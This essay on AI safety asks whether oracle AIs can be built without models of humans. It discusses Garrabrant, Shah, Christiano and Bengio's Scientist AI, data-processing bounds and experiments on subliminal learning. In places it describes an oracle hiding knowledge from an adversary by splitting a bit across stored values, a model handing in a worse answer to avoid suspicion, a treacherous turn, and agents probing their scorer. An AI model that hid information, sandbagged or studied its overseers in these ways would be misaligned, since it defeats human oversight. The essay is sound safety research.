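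Giving the adversary very little time or computing power would also keep it ignorant, because it couldn't learn much about people for itself. According to the comment, the oracle might then learn X and hide it. Suppose X is a single bit, 1 for yes and 0 for no. The oracle could store a random bit in one place and, in another, the same bit if X is 0 or the opposite bit if X is 1. Each stored bit looks random on its own, so an adversary that examines them one at a time learns nothing about X, while the oracle can recover X by comparing them. Hiding X this way would defeat the adversary as well as forgetting it would, so the contest gives the oracle no reason to forget. If knowing X also helped the oracle predict a judge, it would score higher by hiding X than by forgetting it.

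## Whether a capable system would work out who built it

Developers who leave information about people out of an oracle's training are assuming that the oracle cannot infer it. How safe that assumption is depends on how much the oracle would need to infer.

An oracle might conclude only that someone built it. The folding oracle receives one chain of beads after another, and the same exact rule scores every answer, so it could reasonably guess that someone designed this arrangement. An oracle might also infer what its builders are like, for instance that they evolved, make tools and have limited computing power. Or it might learn how its own supervisors think. An oracle that designs bridges, for example, might learn that the engineer who checks its designs distrusts slender piers and never reads appendices.

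To manipulate the engineer, an oracle would have to know how she thinks, or know a good deal about people like her. *Thoughts on Human Models* lists what a system could infer from a good model of human psychology: the mistakes people might make, the loopholes they might overlook and how they might respond to what it does. An oracle that knows only that it has a builder can infer almost none of this. But if it knows that its builders read slowly and tire easily, it could bury an error in a very long answer without knowing anything specific about the person who will read it.

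### Traces in the questions

One reason to expect a capable system to learn about people is that whatever people make carries some trace of them. Kumar and Garrabrant make this point about puzzles and also cite research on learning people's preferences from the state of the world. For example, a path worn across a lawn shows where people want to walk, even when nobody is there.

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008) is about how much a very intelligent reader could learn from such traces. It is set on an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One day the stars begin to change brightness, one star each second, always by a factor of exactly 256. People read each change as a bit (brighter or dimmer) and receive 4,194,304 bits, or half a megabyte, in about seven weeks. Then the changes stop for ten years.

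The bits form a grid of 256 rows and 512 columns. Some scientists think it is a picture of objects in five-dimensional space. When a second grid arrives, its first 128 bits are enough to show that these objects have moved slightly. The third grid shows how their motion is changing. The grids are frames of video, and by the fifth frame, people have worked out much of the physics of another universe and can predict almost exactly what they will see.

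Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein came nowhere near using his observations efficiently. He accepts that one more bit cannot be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. Ten bits can therefore pick out one possibility from about a thousand equally likely ones, and twenty bits one from about a million. He thinks the people in his story fall far short of this limit, and he would bet, though not at extreme odds, that no mind will ever come close to it.

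The people in the story learn much less about the senders than about physics. They receive frames for thousands of years before they see creatures using tentacles to make signs, apparently to teach them the word for "rock". They infer that the senders are not very bright, and their evolutionary psychologists begin to work out how such creatures could have evolved. A million years later, the senders explain how to reply. The people then study the senders' psychology and persuade them to provide internet access. This takes thirty minutes by the senders' clocks, which is about three and a half million years for the people at the story's ratio of half a billion years to three days.

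The story therefore supports a weaker conclusion than people sometimes draw from it. The humans in it work out the senders' physics from a few frames, but they learn how the senders think by watching them and then talking to them. An oracle that sees only chains of beads can't watch its builders or talk to them.

Yudkowsky remarked that a superintelligence with a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. In a 2023 reply, titotal, a computational physicist who writes under that pen name, argued that even the physics in this claim is too optimistic. The first few frames reveal a great deal, but the gains soon shrink. Once an observer knows that the apple falls with constant acceleration, frame 2,001 adds almost nothing to the first 2,000.

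More frames also don't help if they don't show the relevant effect. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about two trillionths of a newton, while a gentle breeze pushes on an apple about ten billion times harder. A video of two apples falling side by side seems to count against Newton's law, because they don't move towards each other. To measure such a force, Henry Cavendish had to build special equipment and shield it from the wind.

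titotal then reveals that the pictures of an apple and of grass in the reply are computer graphics, produced by programs that contain no law of gravitation. The simplest account of a simulated world is whatever rules its programmers bothered to write, and these need not resemble the rules of the programmers' own world. An oracle trained on beads in a flat grid would have no particular reason to think that its builders live in three dimensions.

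This argument about physics also applies to people. A system given a million bridge puzzles might soon learn that the loads are usually the size of a lorry, and the remaining puzzles would mostly repeat that information. It would not learn from them whether an inspector reads appendices, because nothing in the puzzles depends on that.

### How much training can reveal about particular people

The data-processing inequality, a result in information theory, limits what an oracle can learn about its supervisors from training. Under this result, processing a message cannot add information about its source.

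If a friend misreports one coin toss in four, her report gives you about 0.19 bits of information about the toss. A colleague gets the same amount if you pass her report on perfectly, but only about 0.05 bits if you make mistakes at the same rate she does. However cleverly you study her report, you can't learn more than 0.19 bits about the toss without another source.

For an oracle, let J be the facts about these particular supervisors, T everything they put into training, and W the adjustable numbers in the finished oracle. If training works only from T and from random numbers that have nothing to do with J, then:

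I(J; W) ≤ I(J; T)

So the oracle contains no more information about its supervisors than it got from the data, the target process and the design. T has to cover every route by which information could enter, including the developers' choice among trained versions and any quirks of the hardware.

Suppose the developers write a million puzzles, and each independently leaks 0.01 bits of information about them. The total is 10,000 bits, about as much information as three or four pages of English, using Claude Shannon's estimate of roughly one bit per letter. But if the puzzles all hinted at the same yes-or-no fact, such as whether the chief designer is left-handed, the total could not exceed one bit.

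Many weak hints can together reveal a fact. A hint that carries 0.01 bits of information about a yes-or-no question points to the right answer about 56% of the time. With 1,000 such hints, if they are independent, the answer that most of them point to is right more than 99.9% of the time. Developers who inspected the puzzles one at a time could therefore miss a leak that was obvious from the whole collection.

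How much harm 10,000 bits could do depends on what else the oracle knows. Singling out one person among eight billion takes 33 bits. A system that had read most of the internet could use those 33 bits to identify its supervisor, and would then have everything she ever published. An oracle that had never encountered humans would have to use its 10,000 bits to learn both what people are and what its supervisors are like.

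The bound is therefore useful for an oracle trained on generated puzzles but nearly useless for one trained on ordinary text, which can contain books about how people think. It also doesn't measure how much of the available information training would extract. An oracle that can fold chains perfectly without modelling its designers doesn't need to store the 10,000 bits, though it may store some of them anyway.

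### What an oracle could deduce without a leak

The bound covers only facts that could have been different, such as which engineers wrote the puzzles. The system might be able to work out other things about its builders from general laws, without any leaked information.

You could calculate the trillionth digit of pi without being told it, given enough arithmetic. An oracle with enough computing power might similarly work out how natural selection operates, what sorts of minds it tends to produce, and which of those are likely to build machines that answer questions.

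Because someone wants its answers, the oracle could infer that they can't easily compute the answers themselves. It could infer from being rewarded for accuracy in training that they have some use for accurate answers, and perhaps that they are competing with someone. If it also concluded that they had evolved, it might expect them to value their own survival, cooperate with some of their kind and reason by rough shortcuts. These inferences would be uncertain, but an oracle could make them even if its training data contained no facts about humans.

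Garrabrant ran into the same difficulty when he looked for a way to measure human modelling. He called the missing concept "logical mutual information" in the conversation Bensinger published. Such a measure would presumably have to count what an oracle had worked out about people as well as what it had been told.

He was also unsure whether developers could avoid these deductions by keeping an oracle to technical subjects. Reasoning about agents might be "convergent", meaning that any system able to do something very powerful would end up reasoning about them. He was confused about which parts of agency, if any, are convergent. A system might, for example, need to decide how to divide its computing power among tasks, which is a little like being an agent, without ever thinking about itself or anyone else. He called this question a gap in his understanding of what to work on, and thought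 it mattered because the answer could doom many plans.

Deduction has limits too, because evolution could produce many kinds of toolmaker, and an oracle couldn't work out from general laws alone which kind is reading its answers. It might deduce that its readers use shortcuts, but not whether they trust or distrust confident prose. It also couldn't deduce English, so it would struggle to persuade anyone even if it understood them well. The danger is greater if the oracle can combine deduction with leaked information, because general knowledge of evolved minds would make each leaked bit easier to interpret.

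### Reasoning about who computes the inputs

An oracle that tries to work out where its inputs come from could consider more than its own developers. *That Alien Message* describes the extreme case, Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that would need infinite computing power. It considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. Some of those programs simulate universes that contain civilisations, so the method, taken literally, would create infinitely many sentient beings inside its calculations.

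This is the background to Christiano's worry that intelligent beings elsewhere could influence a predictor through its data. They could do this without knowing anything about the predictor's supervisors, as long as the predictor gave their program enough weight.

The size of the worry depends on which explanation of the data is shorter. In Solomonoff induction, each extra bit in a program halves its weight. If the program containing a distant civilisation is 100 bits longer than the plain explanation, its weight is smaller by a factor of about 10³⁰. The worry is therefore smaller for the folding oracle, whose data have a very short explanation. But real training doesn't search every possible program, so it is unclear whether the argument applies to any system developers could build.

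### New questions and a reason to study them

The limit from the data-processing inequality applies to a finished oracle only until someone uses it, because each question gives it new data. By Shannon's estimate, a question of 2,000 letters carries about 2,000 bits, as much information as 200,000 of the puzzles leaked, though only some of it concerns the person asking. If the oracle remembers past questions, the total keeps growing. It could also learn from the follow-up questions that its answers provoke. Developers can limit this by clearing its memory after each answer and using a fixed format for questions.

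A very capable system might also look for such information. Shah expected that a system like this, if it had goals, would seek resources and therefore study the world around it. He thought that limiting an AI to science and engineering would protect its developers for a while, because the AI would need to model them to turn against them at a well-chosen moment, which he called a treacherous turn. But a far more capable system "could just start learning about humans, do it very quickly", and then turn on them.

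The argument depends on the system having goals that reach beyond its current answer. Shah said only that this was reasonable to worry about, but perhaps not to assume. The system would also need a source of information about the engineer. An oracle that receives only chains of beads would have to learn about her from the chains, while a system that can run code or search the internet could look elsewhere.

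In July 2026, AI agents joined an attack on an outside company, most often to find out how their scorer worked. This offers some support for Shah's argument, because the agents gathered information about the system that judged them in order to pursue a goal. However, they had tools and already knew a great deal about computers and the people who run them.

Garrabrant did not dispute the argument as it applied to extremely capable systems, but he wanted to use an AI without human models for a limited job and then stop. As a deliberately silly example, he imagined having it turn Jupiter into a supercomputer and invent a way to scan brains, so that people could run a version of amplification with real human minds. He wasn't sure whether this would already require the level of ability that worried Shah. Shah agreed that nobody needs the most intelligent system possible, and was content to leave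 the rest of the problem for later.

### Models that piece together missing facts

Experiments with language models show that training can teach a system facts that no single document contains. Every model in these experiments first learned from text that people wrote, so the results do not show what an oracle without human data would infer.

The best-known early experiment is by Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five cities code names such as "City 50337" and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to predict each one's distance and direction from named cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. They added small errors to the distances. When they then asked which city a code name stood for, the model answered correctly 56% of the time. When they asked what people there eat, it gave the correct food a 57% probability against alternatives from neighbouring countries.

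The model gave these answers without reasoning in writing and without the distances in its prompt. It seems to have worked out the city during training. GPT-3.5 did worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the training examples in the prompt instead of training it on them. Developers who rely on reading a system's reasoning may therefore miss such inferences, since the reasoning need not appear in writing.

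Another task required the model to combine many weak clues, like the hints in the million puzzles. It saw the results of tosses of a biased coin and had to judge whether the coin landed heads 70% or 80% of the time. Telling these apart with 90% confidence takes at least 122 tosses. The models' direct answers were often wrong, but those trained on the 80% coin consistently gave that figure a higher probability. The researchers could use these probabilities to identify the coin for 22 of 24 copies of GPT-3.5 and all eight copies of GPT-4.

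Treutlein and colleagues called the ability unreliable and thought the models of the time were unlikely to show it where it would matter for safety. When the hidden fact was a pair of mathematical functions with no code name, GPT-3.5 did poorly, though better than chance. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Both models are long out of date, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

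The models were also far from the limit Yudkowsky described. On a globe, exact distances to three suitably placed cities are enough to fix a location, and a few more would be enough if the distances contained errors. GPT-3.5 received about 5,000 examples for each city and still named the wrong city 44% of the time. It could say "Paris" only because it already knew about Paris. An oracle with no knowledge of people might find a pattern in its puzzles without being able to connect it to anything.

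More recently, Højmark and colleagues found that invented documents about a scorer changed how a model behaved, which also shows models acting on what they read in training. Those documents stated the facts openly, though, so the model had less to infer.

### Traits that pass through numbers

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found a stranger route, which they called subliminal learning. They told a language model, the teacher, that it loved a certain animal, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that might refer to the animal and trained a second copy of the model, the student, on the numbers. The student named that animal as its favourite much more often. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a student could even reply in character, with "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

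Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) independently reproduced the effect in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They trained each student on 10,000 sequences and extended the experiment to actors and politicians. One student, based on the model Qwen, mentioned Donald Trump in about 78% of its replies, compared with 0.06% for a student whose teacher had no special preference. Chess moves also carried preferences, though less strongly than numbers. But some students became less likely to name their teacher's favourite animal, and a model called Ministral showed almost no effect.

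They also trained a simple program to distinguish the sequences of a teacher with a preference for pandas from ordinary ones. Given one of each, it identified the panda teacher's sequence about 53% of the time, barely better than chance, and they concluded that the two kinds did not differ meaningfully. But specifying one animal out of ten takes only 3.3 bits. Spread over 10,000 sequences, that is about 0.0003 bits each, far less than the leak from each puzzle in the earlier example. A filter that checks one sequence at a time could easily miss so little information.

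For an oracle, it matters whether a trait can pass between different models. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested this with many small models. They compared students of biased teachers with control students trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's favourite animal a higher probability than any control did, and the typical increase when this happened.

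| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median increase in those runs, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting values, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting values, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting values and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

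In the bottom row, where the teacher and student have different architectures, 774 runs beat every control, whereas chance would rarely produce more than 229. The teacher and student therefore don't need to be related, but the effect is much weaker when they aren't. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap between larger models. After training on a million sequences written by a Qwen model with a preference for cats, a Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, while a student based on Meta's Llama did so in a few per cent. Each setting was run only once.

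*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. Researchers can often give a model a trait by adding a particular pattern to its internal activity. Adding a model's own pattern made it better at predicting the text it had written while showing the trait, but the patterns helped less reliably with text from another model. On this account, the numbers carry the trait in a form mostly specific to the model that wrote them, so an unrelated student can pick up only a little of it.

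Part of the signal can be simply how often each number comes first in a biased teacher's sequences. Tang and colleagues counted these frequencies, then made new sequences by drawing numbers at random to match them. In one family of models, the new sequences kept 40% to 92% of the effect, and in another 5% to 36%. They also found the effect when they trained every part of a small model. This counts against the claim that the effect comes from LoRA, a method that uses less computation because it trains only a small addition to the model.

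Skills can also pass between models. *Beyond Owls* (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters, then trained a student model on the teacher's answers to ordinary instructions. The student got better at counting letters, while a control student, whose teacher had not been trained to count letters, stayed at 26.6% accuracy.

Subliminal learning makes a student model more like its teacher, but nothing suggests that the student forms beliefs about the teacher, let alone about the researchers. It does show that apparently meaningless data can carry more than the people who produced it intended. The folding oracle is fairly safe from this, because its labels come from an exhaustive search, which has no preferences to pass on. Developers would have more reason to worry if they used a language model to write the puzzles, and most reason if the oracle itself started out as a language model. Iterated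 amplification would then train it on answers from earlier copies of itself, and the effect is strongest between copies of the same model.

### Knowing when someone is testing

Research on evaluation awareness comes closest to measuring whether a system understands its own situation. Probes have distinguished tests from ordinary use, which suggests that language models represent the difference, unless the probes were responding only to the layout or wording of the prompts.

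Even if the models do recognise tests, this is weak evidence about an oracle with no human data. Models trained on the internet have read about benchmarks, safety tests and the companies that run them, so they can recognise a familiar situation without deducing from first principles that someone is checking them. The Claude Mythos model that handed in a worse answer to avoid suspicion went further by considering how a person might react, but it had learned from a great deal of writing about cheating and getting caught.

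An oracle could learn to tell training from use without knowing that people exist. The folding oracle trains on short, random chains. If it later receives a long one copied from a real protein, it could tell from the length and the pattern that something has changed, and behave differently. Developers can make this harder by including long and patterned chains in training. A program can score the oracle's answers to these even when nobody knows the best fold.

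## What is lost without human models, and the case for keeping them

The designs that keep an oracle most ignorant of people also confine it to questions such as how a chain of beads folds. Whether they are worth this limit depends on what such an oracle could still do. In the conversation that Bensinger published, Garrabrant hoped that an AI system could do powerful science without modelling humans, that it would be safer than one that models them, and that its science would be enough to "save the world". The participants used this phrase loosely to mean getting humanity safely past the arrival of superhuman AI.

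Garrabrant thought the safety claim moderately likely and gave the last claim a small probability. If the first two claims each had an even chance, and the third had one chance in ten given the others, the chance that all three were true would be 2.5%. He still thought the hope deserved a lot of attention, partly because he had no other plan he considered likely to work.

### Shah's doubts about the three claims

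Shah was more pessimistic about each claim, "but not by much". On the first, he agreed that AI can do some science without learning from people, and gave AlphaFold as proof. But he would have bet against training a system to reason well about science in general this way, because learning to reason from humans seemed much easier.

He accepted the second claim for systems somewhat smarter than people, but not for far smarter ones, which could learn about humans quickly if they had a reason to.

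He would also have bet against the third claim, though he hesitated to do so at 99% confidence. Steve Byrnes, who proposed the self-unaware oracle, had asked for a plausible story. It seemed to him that an AI that can't deal with people couldn't compete with other systems, take over the world or solve the alignment problem. Another participant, Ben Pace, replied that advanced technology brings power, as it would have for someone who invented nuclear weapons in 1800. Shah thought that even that invention would be hard to exploit for anyone who wasn't already a major power. Joe Collman added that whoever gained power this way would still have to make AI safe afterwards.

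Garrabrant had no realistic story to offer for the third claim, so he described a universe whose physics grants unlimited computing power to anyone who can reverse one particular hash, a function that scrambles its input so that working backwards is very hard. An AI that knew only computer science could reverse it, and people could then use the computing power to run an ideal version of amplification with real human minds. The story shows that nothing about intelligence rules out the third claim, but it gives little reason to expect such a shortcut in our own universe.

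### How many bits it takes to specify what people want

Shah had made a more general argument in 2019, in comments on *Thoughts on Human Models*. An AI system could behave in an enormous number of ways, and people want only a few of them. Each bit of information about what people want halves the possibilities, so narrowing N possible behaviours to n takes log₂(N/n) bits.

Suppose a program can generate 2²⁰ footbridge designs, about a million, and a town would be happiest with one of them. Identifying that design takes 20 bits of information. The engineers write down the span, the load and the budget, and 1,024 designs meet all three, so the written requirements supply ten bits. The other ten depend on things nobody wrote down, such as whether two people with prams can pass each other and whether the bridge feels safe at night. An oracle that knows nothing about people can't supply these bits,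 and if it picks one of the 1,024 designs at random, it has a 1 in 1,024 chance of choosing the town's favourite.

General rules, such as that people prefer plans with small side effects, other things being equal, supply only a few bits of information about what people want. Researchers have tried to turn this preference into an impact measure, which penalises a system for changing the world. Shah worried that a measure strict enough to prevent every catastrophe would produce a system that never does anything, because the system would treat those few bits as if they settled the question. He was more hopeful about learning preferences from the state of the world, such as a path worn across a lawn. This supplies more information, and the system treats it as evidence rather than a final answer.

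He concluded that the most useful systems will gather the most information about what people want and interpret it correctly, and that any such system understands people well enough to model them. He contrasted the voice assistant Siri, which he thought followed mostly hand-written rules, with Samantha, the AI companion in the film *Her*. In his view, proposals such as boxing and some kinds of oracle seem to avoid human models only because their supporters argue that they are safe and seldom ask what would make them useful.

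However, people can supply some of the bits themselves. An engineer who looked through all 1,024 designs and chose one would provide the missing ten, though this would be slow. For some questions, hardly any bits are missing. A protein folds the same way whatever anyone wants, so once a biologist has entered its sequence, the oracle needs no more information about her. Shah's argument therefore applies most to tasks whose success depends on how people react, and least to the scientific questions Garrabrant had in mind. Shah made a partial exception for tools built to formal specifications, but expected their performance in each field to reach a limit.

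### What science and mathematics systems show

Existing systems offer some evidence on whether AI can do science without human models. For each system, it helps to ask separately whether a human judge affected its score and whether it contained any information about humans.

AlphaFold comes closest to passing on both counts. Its training compared predicted protein shapes with measured ones, so no score depended on whether a biologist liked a prediction. It also works from protein sequences and structures, which contain very little information about people. Scientists tend to measure proteins that matter in medicine or are easy to crystallise, so the training data reflect a few human interests. But AlphaFold answers only one kind of question, and it doesn't design experiments to test drugs, or decide which diseases to study.

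Formal-proof systems cover a wider range of problems. They write proofs in a language such as Lean, and a checker accepts or rejects each one without human judgement. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof learned from such a checker and, together with a geometry system, reached silver-medal standard on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. But AlphaProof started from a language model trained on human writing, and its developers used another language model to translate problems written by people into Lean. Its success therefore doesn't show that a system without information about humans could have done the same.

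The same distinction applies when a language model writes a mathematics paper with a machine-checked proof. Mathematicians can then accept the theorem without trusting the model, provided the formal statement matches the paper's claim. But they can't tell from the proof how the model's developers scored the model in training, and a model that can write a paper for mathematicians has learned their language and at least some of their habits of explanation. If the paper has no checked proof, mathematicians still have to read the argument and decide whether it convinces them.

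Anthropic (2026) describes a result in theoretical physics where people chose the problem and a language model found a simpler formula for a complicated expression. Physicists have already used this approach on a related calculation. Anthropic thought the problem suited language models unusually well, and left open how far the approach would work on problems with less algebraic structure. The formula was easier to check than to find, but the model had learned from human text and relied on people to choose a worthwhile question.

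Garrabrant's first claim is therefore true for narrow problems like protein folding. For broader scientific reasoning, these examples show that people can often check a model's results without relying on its persuasiveness, but not that the model could have reached those results without first learning from people.

### Correcting how a system reasons

Even if a system could do without human models, its developers might not want it to. Suppose an oracle's bridge designs pass every test in a simulation because the simulation has a bug. Outcome feedback rewards the designs anyway. With process feedback, an engineer who reads the oracle's reasoning can see that it depends on the bug and give that reasoning a low score. However, her corrections also teach the oracle about her.

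After Garrabrant persuaded him of this drawback, Shah was "a little bit more interested" in avoiding human models, but he still would not have put resources into it. He thought an approach based on human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work, considering the whole plan and not only the risks.

Part of his case rested on how he thought reasoning works. He suspected that good reasoning is messy and doesn't follow from a few neat principles, and that nobody can draw a sharp line between reasoning well and reasoning as people want. If so, a system that learned to reason without human feedback would lack something important, and developers would do better to improve safety step by step. He said he would become more optimistic about Garrabrant's approach if he stopped believing some of this.

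They also disagreed about what developers would do if nobody worried about safety. Garrabrant suggested that AI researchers had been building systems to solve problems until safety researchers arrived and added "a lot of really meta human analysis". Shah replied that developers would have started using human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing a rule for scoring every answer. Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right. If so, avoiding human models would mean giving up a convenient method that developers have commercial reasons to use.

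Shah favoured directing AI towards physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing. He saw this as a choice about what to build, largely separate from technical safety research.

Christiano also prefers methods that work even when a system models people well. One example would be a way to get honest answers from the SmartVault's reporter even if it could simulate its judges perfectly. With such a method, developers would not have to limit the system's abilities or keep secrets from it, but Christiano and colleagues have not found one that works in every case they consider plausible.

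### A predictor that models why people say things

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposed Scientist AI in 2025. This design also keeps the human model, but it changes how people's words enter the system's training data. Yoshua Bengio founded a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it.

Its main component, the Predictor, takes a statement y and some context x, and returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the probability that y is true given x. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", to which the Predictor might answer 0.05. Training aims for the probability that an ideal reasoner would reach by starting from broad prior assumptions, P₀, and updating them on the dataset, Dₙ:

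Pₙ(y | x) = P₀(y | x, Dₙ)

Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because the prior assumptions and the data determine every answer, regardless of what effect the answer would have. The target can still be wrong if the data are misleading or too few.

Before training, a process called contextualization sorts the data into two kinds of record. Direct measurements, the outputs of programs and proven theorems count as facts. Almost everything else becomes a communication act, which is a record of what a source said and when. For example, the Flat Earth Society's claim that the Earth is constantly accelerating upwards would enter the data only as the fact that the society published it on its website in 2025. Text that makes no claim, such as "Hello!", also becomes a fact when it is recorded with its speaker.

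A system trained only to predict these records would still learn what people say. The design therefore requires that whenever a record shows someone claiming X, the system considers whether X is true as part of explaining the claim. The truth of X is a latent variable, meaning the data don't include it and the system must infer it from what it would explain. A component called the Explainer proposes latent variables, and the Predictor estimates their probabilities. Training adjusts those estimates so that together they account for the records.

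Suppose a bridge has an even chance of being sound, and its inspector works for the company that built it. She reports 95% of sound bridges as sound, but also 60% of unsound ones. If she reports this bridge as sound, the probability that it is rises only to 0.475 / (0.475 + 0.30), or 61%. A strain gauge on the bridge then gives a high reading, which happens with 10% of sound bridges and 80% of unsound ones. If the two kinds of evidence are otherwise independent, the probability falls to 17%.

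| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| The inspector's next report will call the bridge sound | 66% |
| The bridge is sound | 17% |

The first row is judge prediction and the second is honest answering. The Predictor can give either figure, depending on which statement it receives. To get the second figure right, it has to account for the inspector often calling unsound bridges sound, so a model of a human makes the answer more accurate. Without that model, the system could not estimate how reliable she is.

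### Whether "true" comes to mean true

The table depends on the system taking "the bridge is sound" as a claim about the bridge. The data never include the truth of most contested claims, so the system gets no direct training on what these statements mean. Bengio and colleagues argue that the intended meaning gives the shortest explanation of the data. If a bridge is unsound, that fact can explain a worried letter, a newspaper story in another language and a reading on a strain gauge. A system that ignored it would have to explain each separately. They present this as an assumption that researchers should test.

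Christiano's hidden chair example shows how the assumption could fail. If everyone who looks around a room misses a chair, "there are four chairs" could come to mean "a careful person would count four chairs" and still explain everything people wrote about the room. Only a record that doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight, such as the weight on the floor, would distinguish the two meanings. Such records are probably rarest for the questions people most need help with.

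Bengio argues in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie, so people could trust it when it was confident. This holds only if factual statements keep their intended meaning. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which is the problem of the SmartVault, because the system could hold beliefs in a form that no sentence expresses.

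### Forecasts, harm and a safety bound

Unlike a counterfactual oracle, the Predictor can take into account the effect of publishing its answer. It treats a published forecast as an intervention, meaning a change that someone makes from outside, and predicts what would follow. A forecast q is then consistent if:

q = Q(y | x, do(publish q))

At least two forecasts for the theatre that might close, 40% and 95%, are consistent, meaning that each would stay accurate after people read it. Training does not favour either one in the Predictor. A separate program, called the scaffold, chooses between them using written rules that people can audit, and these can include a rule to choose the less harmful forecast. People would then receive a consistent forecast, and the oracle would have gained nothing by steering them towards closure.

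The scaffold also checks whether an answer is dangerous to release. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a procedure would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, and a 30% chance that revealing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold withholds the answer. The scaffold withholds any answer that would raise the natural logarithm of the odds of harm by a set threshold or more. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would multiply the odds by about 42, which raises the logarithm by about 3.7. This check also needs a human model, because it has to predict what the user would do with the answer.

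Training might accidentally produce a Predictor that underestimates harm so consistently that dangerous answers get past the check. Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on this risk:

chance of a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

Both terms depend on grouping all possible Predictors by their training loss, which measures how far each is from the ideal probabilities. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, training would have at most a one in a million chance of producing a dangerous Predictor.

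The proof takes a few lines once C is known to be finite, so the safety case depends on how small C and R are. Nobody can calculate either directly. Bengio and colleagues suggest that R is tiny by imagining a Predictor that supervises a mental-health chatbot. To cause serious harm, the Predictor might have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If each mistake independently had a 1% chance, the chance of all 10,000 would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

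The paper presents this only as an illustration, and its theorem doesn't assume that the mistakes are independent. Independence matters because a single flaw, such as overlooking harm that builds up slowly, could cause all 10,000 mistakes. According to an appendix, dangerous Predictors might not be rare if the harmful errors lined up with changes that hardly affect the training loss. The bound doesn't cover harm from honest mistakes, deliberate misuse or interactions between several Predictors.

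The 2026 paper contains definitions, arguments and proofs but no experiments, though it does propose some tests. Researchers could ask about the same claim in both forms, as a fact and as something a person said, and check that the answers differ where they should. They could also check that a factual answer stays the same when the question is rephrased or translated. A third test is to search for dangerous Predictors among those with similar losses. This search could refute the claim that R is small if it found many, but it could not prove the claim by finding none.

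### Whether acting on the answers creates an agent

Critics object that an oracle becomes an agent as soon as people act on its advice. If someone asks what code to put in a robot and installs whatever the oracle suggests, the oracle's answer controls the robot's arms.

One reply is that the danger comes from how a system chooses its outputs. An agent that pursues a certain result will adjust its advice to how it expects people to respond, in order to get that result. An oracle that reports what is true has no such reason to adjust its answers. People may still use an answer harmfully, but the oracle didn't choose it for that purpose. Self-fulfilling forecasts are an exception, because people's response to the forecast helps determine whether it is true.

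*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) treats agency as a matter of degree that depends on affordances (the ways a system can act on the world), goal-directedness and intelligence. Scientist AI limits the first two while increasing the third. On this account, the critics are partly right, because a scaffold that installs code in a robot gives the combined system a way to act, and a scaffold that searches for the code most likely to achieve something also gives it a goal.

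Bengio and colleagues accept that a system containing their Predictor may be an agent even if the Predictor isn't. They want any goals to be written in the scaffold's code, where people can read them. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for a podcast in 2026, reports that Bengio has extended the design and believes the Predictor can become a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees. The paper with the safety bound leaves the safety of such agents to future work.

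Searching can still cause problems even when people can read the goal. Suppose a scaffold asks the Predictor to check 1,000 bridge designs, of which only ten are good. If the Predictor recognises all ten but mistakenly approves 1% of the others, it will approve about ten bad designs as well, so about half of the approved designs will be bad even though the Predictor isn't trying to deceive anyone. If an agentic model proposed the designs and learned from which ones passed, it could find the Predictor's mistakes much faster.

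### Whether developers would accept the loss

Arbital's behaviorist genie, which is barred from modelling minds in detail, gives up far more than Scientist AI does. Arbital lists it as one of the few restricted designs that might be safer to build and still able to do something important. But it calls the restriction very severe, because it rules out obvious ways for an AI to learn what people value.

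Christiano argued in a comment under the entry that people were very unlikely to accept such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed, and either a very well-coordinated group had taken over the world or the world itself had become very well coordinated. He also doubted that such a restriction would make the control problem much easier. He could imagine the idea becoming relevant one day, but didn't think it worth attention until researchers ran out of more urgent problems.

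Shah similarly concluded in 2019 that research on avoiding human models would matter only if nobody built the most useful systems before solving the problems those models cause. This might happen through strong global coordination, or if one developer got far enough ahead to hold back and stop everyone else. In the second case, the developer would need its AI's help to gain control. But an AI without human models couldn't predict how society would respond to any step, so people would have to devise the plan and use the AI only for particular technologies.

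A reader of Bensinger's transcript asked why companies would use these methods instead of whatever gave the best results most quickly and cheaply. The reader added that regulators would struggle to write rules about such technical differences in training. Shah answered that he and Garrabrant both knew about these incentives and probably agreed on how strong they were. He guessed that Garrabrant would say every plan has some hard step, since the default outcome is so bad.

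How much developers would lose by avoiding human models depends on the product. A system that predicts protein shapes would lose nothing if it couldn't understand its users, but a general assistant would lose most of what its customers pay for. The same company could sell both, so keeping human models out of the protein system wouldn't make the assistant any safer. Avoiding human models would reduce the overall risk only if the restricted systems replaced riskier ones or made those easier to control.

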